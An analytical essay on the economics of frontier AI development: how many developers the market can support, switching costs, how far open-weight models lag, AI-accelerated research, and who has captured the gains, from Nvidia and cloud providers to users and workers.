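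Synthetic data, which is generated by computer rather than collected from people, could make up for a lack of users. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) doubts that it will in general. It works best where people understand the underlying facts well enough to simulate them, as with images or protein folding. An established company can use the same methods, and its larger collection of real data will include more of the unusual cases that a good simulation needs.

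Methods that learn more from less data have a similarly mixed effect. They help small companies build useful products, but *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) points out that a method that increases use of a product by 5 per cent is worth most to the company with the most users. A small improvement may also matter more to a company whose product is nearly good enough for a demanding use. If hospitals buy only software that is right 99 per cent of the time, going from 98.5 to 99 per cent is worth more than going from 80 to 90.

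### Switching models and assistants

Business customers do much of the learning themselves, because they tune their instructions and tests to one model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* shows how a developer could exploit this through its choice of price and openness, meaning how much information and how many tools it publishes.

Suppose it costs a company $10 million to adapt a new model, but after a year's experience it can adapt the next version of its current model for $4 million. A rival's model is worth $4 million more to the company. If the current developer has published tools that also help with other models, adapting the rival's costs $7 million, which is $3 million more than staying, so the company switches. If the developer keeps its tools private, adapting the rival's model costs $9 million, which is $5 million more than staying, so the company stays. With more experience,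 it could adapt the next version of its current model for $2 million and would stay in either case.

The developer's best strategy therefore changes as this learning gets stronger. If customers learn little, it charges a high price, publishes everything and accepts that they will leave. If they learn more, it keeps the high price but publishes less. If they learn a great deal, it lowers its price so that they use the model heavily, and can then publish more.

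A law that required full openness could backfire in the last case. The developer would no longer expect to keep its customers, so it would raise its price at once, and customers might adapt the model less. The problem can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model. This is a theoretical result, and it matters only if experience with one model is hard to transfer.

Evidence on switching is mixed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly data on every model version sold on a large marketplace. A frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks, and newer rival versions took four-fifths of what it lost. Developers withdrew versions after about 16 months. Leading models' shares would not fall so fast if data or habit protected them strongly.

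But buyers on a marketplace can switch most easily, since one account gives them access to many developers' models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* found that companies that buy directly seldom leave a provider. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* predicts that companies will build up integrations and internal routines around one model until a competitor has to be dramatically better to win them over. It also says that AI tools could weaken this lock-in. An agent that can rewrite a company's software for a new model would make switching much cheaper.

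Public evidence is hard to find on how many people who use assistants at home or at work use several, or how often they switch. Stored memory could matter more for these users than any data loop. A search engine needs little information about you, but an assistant may have stored your clients' names, your diet and how you like to write. Suppose a self-employed accountant spent 20 hours teaching her AI assistant and values her time at $50 an hour. Starting again with a rival would take $1,000 of her time, and if the rival saved her $5 a month, she would need nearly 17 years to recover it. If she could export the memory and check it in two hours, she would need 20 months.

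This kind of memory protects a company even if nothing it learns from one user helps it serve another. A newcomer with a better model can still attract people who have not yet settled on an assistant, but it would struggle to attract those who have.

Defaults are likely to matter too, particularly for assistants built into phones, browsers and office software. The search experiment suggests that they would most affect people who never try anything else. The effect may be weaker in AI than in search, because new models appear every few months with a lot of publicity, which gives people occasions to compare, and because people who pay $20 a month have a regular reminder to reconsider that users of free search don't. People whose assistant comes free with software they already have don't get that reminder either, so bundling looks more likely than the data loop to keep a mediocre assistant in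 use.

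## How many frontier developers the market can support

Even if customers switched freely to the best model, the market might support only a few developers, because each has to earn back what it spends on training. The earlier worked example comparing one developer with two can also show how many would survive.

### The free-entry condition

In the example, each use of AI costs 2 to run, training costs 10, and buyers want 12 − P uses at a price of P. Let S stand for the size of the market, so that buyers want S × (12 − P) uses in total. S was 1 in the example and would be 2 if the number of buyers doubled. Suppose N identical developers each choose how much to sell, as in the Cournot model. Each sells 10S/(N + 1), and the price settles at 2 + 10/(N + 1). Multiplying a developer's sales by its margin over running costs gives its earnings before it pays for training:

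100S/(N + 1)²

Developers keep entering as long as these earnings would cover the fixed cost, F. Economists call this the free-entry condition.

| Market size (S) | Fixed cost (F) | Developers | Price | Profit of each after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5.33 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 3.67 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 5.33 | 4.4 |

If a market supports two developers, one four times as large supports five rather than eight, because each newcomer takes sales from the others and lowers the price they can all charge. If the fixed cost also rises fourfold, the market still supports only two. The number of developers, N, depends on the ratio of market size S to fixed cost F, and N + 1 grows only with the square root of that ratio.

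The condition gives the number of developers that can stay in business, which may not be the best number for society. In the smallest market in the table, the second developer adds less to total surplus than it spends on training. It enters anyway because much of what it earns comes from sales taken from the first. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), in the Minnesota Law Review, defends having few developers on different grounds. It argues that today's AI industry is very innovative with only a few firms, and that the hope of monopoly profit can be essential to innovation. Breaking up monopoly power could then raise prices and lower quality in the long run. But OpenAI's habit of updating GPT-4 just after a rival overtook it suggests that competition also pushes developers to innovate.

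The number also depends on how developers compete. If they sold identical models and competed only on price (Bertrand competition), only one could cover its training costs, however large the market. If their models suit different users, developers can charge more, so more of them can survive.

### When firms choose their own fixed costs

So far we have treated F as set by technology, but firms often choose how much to spend, as the economist John Sutton pointed out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). He compared food and drink industries in six rich countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets could be much less concentrated. In industries that advertised heavily, such as breakfast cereal, a few firms kept large shares even in the biggest countries, because firms in bigger markets spent more on their brands.

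Spending on a better AI model can work like spending on a brand. In the market with five developers, each earns 11.1 and pays 10 for training. If one of them spends another 10 on a better model, and buyers will pay 1 more per use for it, its earnings rise to 25 and its profit rises from 1.1 to 5. Each of its rivals then earns 9, which doesn't cover the cost of training, so they have to match the improvement or leave. If every developer that stays spends 20, the market has room for three.

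In the smallest market, with two developers, the same improvement would have raised a developer's earnings by only 4.9, so neither would have paid 10 for it. An improvement costs the same however many people use it, so it is more profitable in a bigger market. Growth in demand can therefore lead to larger training runs instead of more developers.

This escalation is weaker if extra money buys little extra quality, as Amodei suggested of his own company's research, or if customers want different things. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton described the market for flowmeters, which measure liquids and gases in pipes. Manufacturers spend heavily on research, but no small group of them dominates, because different uses need different kinds of meter. The AI market would be similar if the best model for programming had little in common with the best model for medicine. So far, general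 models have done well at both, so the firm that spends most on a general model can compete across markets.

### Costs and sales since 2023

Developers seldom publish what their latest models cost, so any figure for 2026 is an extrapolation. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used to train frontier models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. Spending on that compute grew more slowly, about 3.1-fold a year, because chips were getting cheaper. If spending kept growing at that rate from the $130 million of compute used for Gemini Ultra in 2023, a comparable frontier model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. They note that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by about the end of the decade, but also that no industry can outgrow the whole economy for long.

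The extrapolation could be far too low or far too high. It leaves out trial runs and most research, which would raise the cost, but OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which breaks the trend. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, but that includes answering customers, so it spent less than that on compute for training and research. Staff are a further fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra say that newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire people from the leading laboratories, because it takes years to train more researchers.

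Sales have also grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that customers spent $3 billion on generative AI in 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales alone were running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026, over 20 times the 2023 estimate for the whole market. The extrapolated training cost rose about 30-fold over the same period.

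If total sales grew 40-fold and fixed costs 30-fold, the ratio of sales to fixed costs would rise by a third, and a market with room for two developers in 2023 would still have room for only two. These figures are too rough to establish which has grown faster, but they show that a huge increase in demand need not make room for many more developers.

### Who is near the top

When Korinek and Vipra first described the market in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' preferences. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic held the top four places. In a head-to-head comparison, users would have preferred OpenAI's model to fourth-placed Anthropic's only about 58 per cent of the time.

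In 2026 the top group is about the same size, but its members have changed. Closed models held the first four places in the Artificial Analysis ranking on 1 September and open-weight models the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, described as Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

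xAI, now SpaceXAI, is missing from that list. Its rapid rise to third place in 2024 suggested that money could buy entry. Two years later it rents data centres to Anthropic and Google. Its models are still good, but its experience suggests that getting to the top once is easier than paying to stay there with each new generation.

Meta took longer. Its first Llama model, in February 2023, was clearly behind the frontier, and Korinek and Vipra thought Meta could matter in the market only by giving it away. Muse Wonder came more than three and a half years later. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell it through. Three days after releasing Muse Wonder, Meta also gave away Muse Spark Open, a smaller model that can run on two desktop computers. Patience says Meta makes no money directly from either model.

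A company like Meta can enter even when the free-entry condition leaves no room for another developer. In the smallest market in the table, a third developer would earn 6.25 and lose 3.75 after paying for training. It would still enter if having its own model were worth more than 3.75 to its other businesses. The two existing developers would then also earn 6.25 each, and an independent one would eventually have to leave. Meta's entry is therefore weak evidence that sales of AI can support another developer, and it makes it harder for companies that depend on those sales to survive. The same applies to Amazon, which released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

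Several smaller developers left the race in 2024 without a conventional merger. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founders, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training played an important part. They compare AI developers to the early internet platforms, many of which accepted losses in the hope of being among the few survivors. If today's developers have the same hope, there may be more of them than the market can support in the long run.

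### How far behind the free models are

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge extra for being ahead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they take to match closed models, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

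| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

These figures show no clear trend since 2024. They also slightly understate how far open-weight models lag, because the delay grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka notes that the closed developers may also have had private models that reached the same scores earlier.

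Other estimates are similar. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. At the frontier, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. When it can complete 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about 7 hours, a difference that people whose tasks take an hour would hardly notice.

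Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging every generation of models with the same tests, since each test reflects what models could do when it was written. In their view, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

The sooner a free equivalent of a closed model appears, the fewer closed developers can survive. Suppose a model has to earn $4 billion above its running costs to pay for training. If a free equivalent arrives after six months, the developer needs about $670 million a month. If it arrives after three, the developer needs $1.3 billion a month. Many customers stay after an equivalent appears, which eases the pressure, but each developer still has to earn back more of its training costs early.

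### What prices reveal

Models as good as the best of 2023 now cost roughly a thousandth as much per token. The average price buyers paid changed little over the same period, because many of them moved to better models.

These price falls are weak evidence about the number of developers. In the worked example, going from one seller to an unlimited number would lower the price from 7 to 2, or by 71 per cent, so a fall of 99.9 per cent must come mainly from cheaper chips, smaller models and better software. A single developer would have passed on some of these savings too. In the example, a monopolist whose running cost fell from 2 to 1 would lower its price from 7 to 6.5, while competing sellers pricing at cost would lower theirs from 2 to 1.

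Average prices can also fall because buyers switch to cheaper models. Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, reported that open-weight models handled 56 per cent of its tokens in August 2026 and that its average price per token fell by 23.2 per cent (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Some of that fall probably reflects such switching rather than developers cutting prices.

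### Why market shares are hard to measure

Competition authorities usually start by calculating each firm's market share. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) examines four ways to do this for AI models: turnover, tokens, downloads and website visits. He finds that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to get.

Market shares based on revenue leave out models that people run themselves. In the 2023 figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent, while Meta's Llama did not appear because it was free. Microsoft was selling services built on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's share rises to 69 per cent if sales are credited to the company that trained the model rather than the one that sold the service.

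Frontier developers rank differently by users than by revenue. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) found that Claude made 61 per cent more revenue from mobile apps than Google's Gemini, with about one twenty-fifth as many users. Those figures come from app stores, so they leave out sales to businesses, and Google may be content to earn its money elsewhere.

Tokens measure use, but their value varies widely. If open-weight models handled 56 per cent of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, they would take only 11 per cent of the spending. AI agents complicate the comparison further because they use tokens to reread their own work many times. Agents sent 79 per cent of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Conversable Economist's *US China Competition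 for AI Markets* (2026) notes that web traffic excludes organisations that download a model. Chinese sites' share of visits rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent in February 2025, after DeepSeek's release, but the number of people running DeepSeek's models on their own machines is unknown.

Marketplaces also have unusual customers. AIMultiple's *LLM Market Share* notes that OpenRouter's totals exclude requests that customers pay for through their own accounts with a developer, which leaves out many large companies. Lambert, who runs a public dashboard that tracks the use of open-weight models, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

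Thomas concludes that where market shares cannot be measured well, authorities should look directly at how firms affect competition instead of treating market definition, market shares and the test of market power as separate steps. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes indicators that include markups, entry, innovation, changes in rank, ease of switching and access to inputs such as chips. On those indicators, the AI market looks more competitive than the 2023 shares suggested, but access to chips remains a weak point because a few companies own most of them.

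### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could produce a large monopoly if further progress does not become harder too quickly. Unlike the data feedback loop, it does not require customers, so a company could pull ahead with a model it never released.

How far a lead grows depends on the size of each gain relative to the one before. Suppose a developer one month ahead of its rival uses its better model to gain another 0.7 of a month, then uses that gain to add 0.49, and so on. The lead levels off at about 3.3 months. If each gain were instead 1.1 times the previous one, the lead would grow without limit.

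METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers, so at least one leader thinks its methods would help its rivals.

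OpenAI's models also seem to be improving faster. In November 2026 the company published a measure of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of its own code after pre-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, found that prediction error (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

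That acceleration need not come from AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then released several improvements at once, around March 2026. On this reading, much of the jump comes from delayed improvements, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up. The measure also covers only part of what makes a model good, since it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training and teaches a model to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered a hypothesis for this on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

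The order in which the companies sped up is the most relevant evidence on how many developers the market can support. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason and took the lead. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, and it then caught up and took the lead. If each company doubled its pace once by adopting a similar method, the evidence fits imitation at least as well as a feedback loop that favours whoever is ahead. Davidson (2026) disagrees in part in *Updates from METR report*, because he thinks the METR findings make it moderately more likely that AI progress will accelerate once AI does all the research, even if compute stays the same.

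Public releases do not yet show open-weight models taking longer to catch up with the leaders, which would be expected if the leaders were pulling ahead. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64. But the gap in ability can grow even if the delay does not. If the leaders now improve twice as fast as before, a follower that stays three months behind is twice as far behind in ability.

### What a financial bust would do

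A crash could reduce the number of developers much faster. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that an AI bust like the earlier railway busts could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*). After the financial panic of 1893, many American railways went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them into a few large systems.

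Under the free-entry condition, a fall in demand would reduce the number of developers. Suppose a market with five developers shrinks by half. All five stay open at first, because they have already paid for training and still earn more than it costs to run their models. When they need to train new models, though, the market has room for only three. Those that leave might have better models than some that stay, because Google, Meta and Amazon can draw on other profits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on investors and AI sales. Cloud companies that already own stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would be natural buyers, and competition authorities are usually more willing to approve a takeover when the alternative is bankruptcy.

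Other buyers could lead to a different result. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares AI with the telecoms companies that laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. He expects investors to lose heavily and utilities and infrastructure funds to buy the assets cheaply. Cheap computing would lower the cost of training. If demand and the fixed cost both fell by half, the market would still have room for five developers. But the new owners would have to rent to anyone who pays. If the hyperscalers bought the data centres, they could keep the cheap capacity for their own models.

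AI chips also lose their value faster than fibre or railway track. A new developer could use a bankrupt company's buildings and power connections for decades, but it would soon have to replace the chips. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a bust is unlikely to spread the benefits as widely as earlier ones did, because the companies that own the infrastructure can keep more of the gains. It suggests that open-weight models may be an exception. Anyone with a copy could keep using and improving such a model after its developer went bankrupt, although somebody else would have to pay to train its successor.

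## Who has received the gains so far

Nvidia has earned far more profit from AI than any developer of models. The table compares its latest quarter with results from two cloud businesses and from Anthropic, the first company focused on frontier models to go public. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including wages, research and wear on equipment, but not interest or tax.

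| Business | Period | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | $67 |
| Amazon's cloud business | 2025 | $128.7 billion | $45.6 billion | $35 |
| Google's cloud business | 2025 | $58.7 billion | $13.9 billion | $24 |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –$3 |

The cloud figures come from the results Amazon and Alphabet published in early 2026. They exclude this year's growth and cover all cloud services, not just AI.

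### Chips

The products Nvidia sold in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 cost it about $29 billion to make, and it spent another $9.2 billion on research, sales and administration. Its net income, after tax and other items, was $65.3 billion. Hyperscalers supplied $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

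Some of this profit is probably rent. If Nvidia had priced the same products to earn a gross margin of 50 per cent, roughly what its smaller competitor AMD earned in 2025, buyers would have paid $58 billion and Nvidia would still have made an operating profit of $20 billion. The company also paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks, three times its operating expenses.

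Cheaper chips would not necessarily have helped AI users, though. While chips are scarce, a cloud company that got them at half price could still rent them out at the market rate and keep the difference. Users would gain only once chip supply grew or cloud companies had to compete harder for customers.

Much of the money that buys chips also comes from investors, or from profits that hyperscalers earn elsewhere. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that Nvidia was one of seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Anthropic will spend much of what it raised on computing. If sales of AI disappoint, the shareholders of cloud companies and developers will have paid for Nvidia's profits without earning much.

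### Cloud companies

A company that is building quickly looks better when measured by operating profit than by cash flow. If a cloud company buys $100 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, it deducts only $20 billion from its first-year profit, although it has spent all $100 billion. If the servers become obsolete after three years, the early profits were overstated.

Amazon's shareholders own a profitable cloud business that so far gives them little cash. The company as a whole brought in $139.5 billion of cash from its operations in 2025 and spent $128.3 billion of it, after small deductions, on property and equipment. That left $11.2 billion, down from $38.2 billion in 2024.

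Amazon and Google have also gained by owning part of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon recorded a $62.9 billion rise in the value of its private investments, mainly its Anthropic shares, between January and September 2026. That is more than its cloud business earned in all of 2025, but Amazon would have to sell the shares to turn the gain into cash.

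Google and Amazon also receive money from Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. These commitments are more than four times what the two companies have invested in Anthropic, though the companies must pay for the data centres out of them. Cloud companies also take a fee when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces. Sales through these marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

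### Developers

Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $1.26 billion. More than half of its expenses went to computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company has made an operating profit in only one of its last seven quarters.

Anthropic's third-quarter loss came partly from an unusual item, $2 billion in non-cash charges that Nolan reports it took for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted margin, 15 per cent in the third quarter, which excludes both these charges and pay in shares. Pay in shares is still a cost to the other owners, because it reduces their portion of the company.

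Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender can exchange a $100 loan for ten shares and the share price rises from $10 to $30, the lender can claim shares worth $300. The company then records a $200 loss, although it has paid nothing out. Anthropic's loss therefore grew as investors valued the company more highly.

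Less is known about OpenAI, which does not publish full accounts. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion in July. Annualised revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so it overstates a fast-growing company's sales over the past year. The paper also mentions a report that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public until 2027.

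PitchBook (2026), a company that collects data on private investment, estimated that Anthropic had 37 cents of annualised revenue for every dollar of capital it had used, and OpenAI 16 cents. OpenAI appears to have spent more to reach similar sales. Anthropic had used $126.8 billion and had not yet produced any cash for its investors overall. Investors still value both companies highly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest valuation target, which had been reduced, as $1.25 trillion.

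### What a $1.5 trillion valuation assumes

On 20 November Anthropic completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A company can be worth that much while losing money because its shares are claims on future profits, which investors expect to be very large.

If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and Anthropic pays no dividends for five years, the company must be worth $2.4 trillion by late 2031. If its profits grow by 4 per cent a year after that, it needs to be earning about $145 billion a year after tax by then, or 6 per cent of that value. A company that kept 30 cents of every dollar of revenue as after-tax profit would need annual sales of about $480 billion, seven times Anthropic's third-quarter pace.

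These figures change a great deal with investors' mood. Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price the same calculation requires profits of about $195 billion a year, although the business had not changed overnight.

The price also reflects expected rent. Investors have put roughly $250 billion into Anthropic, counting PitchBook's $126.8 billion and the $119.5 billion raised in November, and the company is worth about six times that. If a newcomer could build an equal developer for $250 billion, competition would eventually push Anthropic's value down towards that figure. Buyers of its shares must therefore expect that $250 billion would not be enough to copy it, much as Amodei argued that $100 billion would not be enough for a newcomer.

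Part of the difference compensates investors for losses on AI developers that fail, and so is not rent. If only one in three developers succeeds, a successful one has to be worth three times what investors put in for them to break even. That would still leave about half of Anthropic's value unexplained, and investors may be wrong about that value.

Anthropic's spending commitments make the bet riskier. Of the $895.4 billion it has committed, $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year. Its revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, so it has to keep growing to cover these payments. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst quoted by MarketWatch, thought Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. That estimate looks mild for a company that could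 not cover its costs.

### People who use AI

Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI, which company accounts do not record. They asked Americans to choose between using generative AI for another month and giving it up for a sum of money, and varied the sum to find how many would accept each amount. The average user wanted $98 a month to give it up. With 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion that the main AI companies earned from American consumers.

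Stanford's AI Index for 2026 estimated AI's value to consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026 and found that the median user's valuation had tripled in a year. If these estimates are roughly right, consumers have received several times what they have paid.

The figures warrant caution for three reasons. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. An average also hides big differences, since a student who relies on a chatbot every day may want $500 and someone who uses it for recipes may want $5. And a month without AI is harder if everyone else still has it, so part of what a student asks for may be compensation for falling behind classmates.

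The estimates also measure what users would lose if all generative AI disappeared, so they don't show how much users gain from having several developers. Suppose someone values AI at $98 a month and pays $20, which gives her a surplus of $78. If a single seller raised the price to $60, she would keep paying, but her surplus would fall to $38. The $40 difference is her gain from competition. Estimating that gain for the whole country would require knowing what a single seller would charge.

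### Businesses

Business customers have gained from lower prices. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, equal to 3.5 per cent of third-quarter revenue. Businesses also pay for AI in the hope of producing more, and whether they do depends on the measure used.

In a 2026 study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

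Both figures could be right. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the work needed to release a program, and planning, testing and review take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and the other work takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77 per cent of the original time, and a team can release 30 per cent more programs. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could release only 56 per cent more.

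Downloads matter most for judging who gains. If a software company spends $1 million a year on AI and releases 30 per cent more programs but sells no more than before, it is $1 million worse off, and its AI supplier has $1 million more revenue. The company may keep paying because its competitors are releasing more programs too. Revenue at Anthropic or Nvidia therefore isn't proof that their customers have benefited. But downloads miss software that firms write for their own use and improvements to existing programs, so the real gain is probably larger than download counts show.

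### Workers

Workers who use AI have so far received little of the benefit in their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed jobs to official records of their earnings. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but only 3 to 7 per cent of that gain appeared in their pay. For someone who earns $50,000, AI would save time worth $1,500 a year and raise pay by about $45 to $105. The surveys were done in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents became common.

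Young people looking for their first jobs may have lost more. A Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but it found no widespread displacement of workers overall. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used payroll records to compare workers within the same firms, so that one company's bad year would not look like an effect of AI. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held up, and firms adjusted by employing fewer young people, with little change in pay.

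Evidence from other countries is less clear. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused a fall in youth hiring, because hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI.

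These findings can all be true. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of the workforce. A 19 per cent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.4 per cent, which is easy to miss in national figures. The Canadian result is a good reason to doubt that AI explains the whole fall in youth hiring, since interest rates rose and the post-pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time as ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't fully solve this problem, because a firm that is short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first.

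### Concentration or automation

The employment studies compare jobs that are more or less exposed to AI. They measure the effect of employers using AI, whoever sells it, so they can't show that having few sellers has caused job losses. Cheaper AI from many competing developers might well have replaced more junior staff, as Lehr and Restrepo's argument about monopoly prices implies.

Athey and Scott Morton's double harm would require developers to charge high prices and keep the proceeds. Anthropic's operating loss is weak evidence against this, because its customers may pay well above the cost of running a model while the company spends the extra on training the next one. Some of that money then goes to its scarce, well-paid staff, and a good deal goes to the companies that supply computing.

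The markup on chips gives a rough idea of how much concentration could be adding to users' bills. Suppose a developer spends $55 of every $100 on computing, and half of that on chips. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75 to 50 per cent, the chips would cost $13 or $14 less, and users would pay about 13 per cent less if everyone passed on the saving. The figure is probably lower for Anthropic, which runs many of its models on Google's and Amazon's chips. Quality-adjusted prices have fallen by several times that much since 2024.

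So far, concentration has probably had more effect on who holds the profits than on employment or the price of AI. That could change if developers competed less, since Anthropic's investors are counting on profits the company does not yet make.

### Who owns the shares

Most of the rise in the value of Anthropic's shares happened before ordinary investors could easily buy them. The company was valued at $965 billion after a private fundraising in May 2026, and at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public six months later. Up to 20 per cent of the public offering was reserved for individual investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Investors who bought at $83 a share had a combined paper gain of about $32 billion when trading opened.

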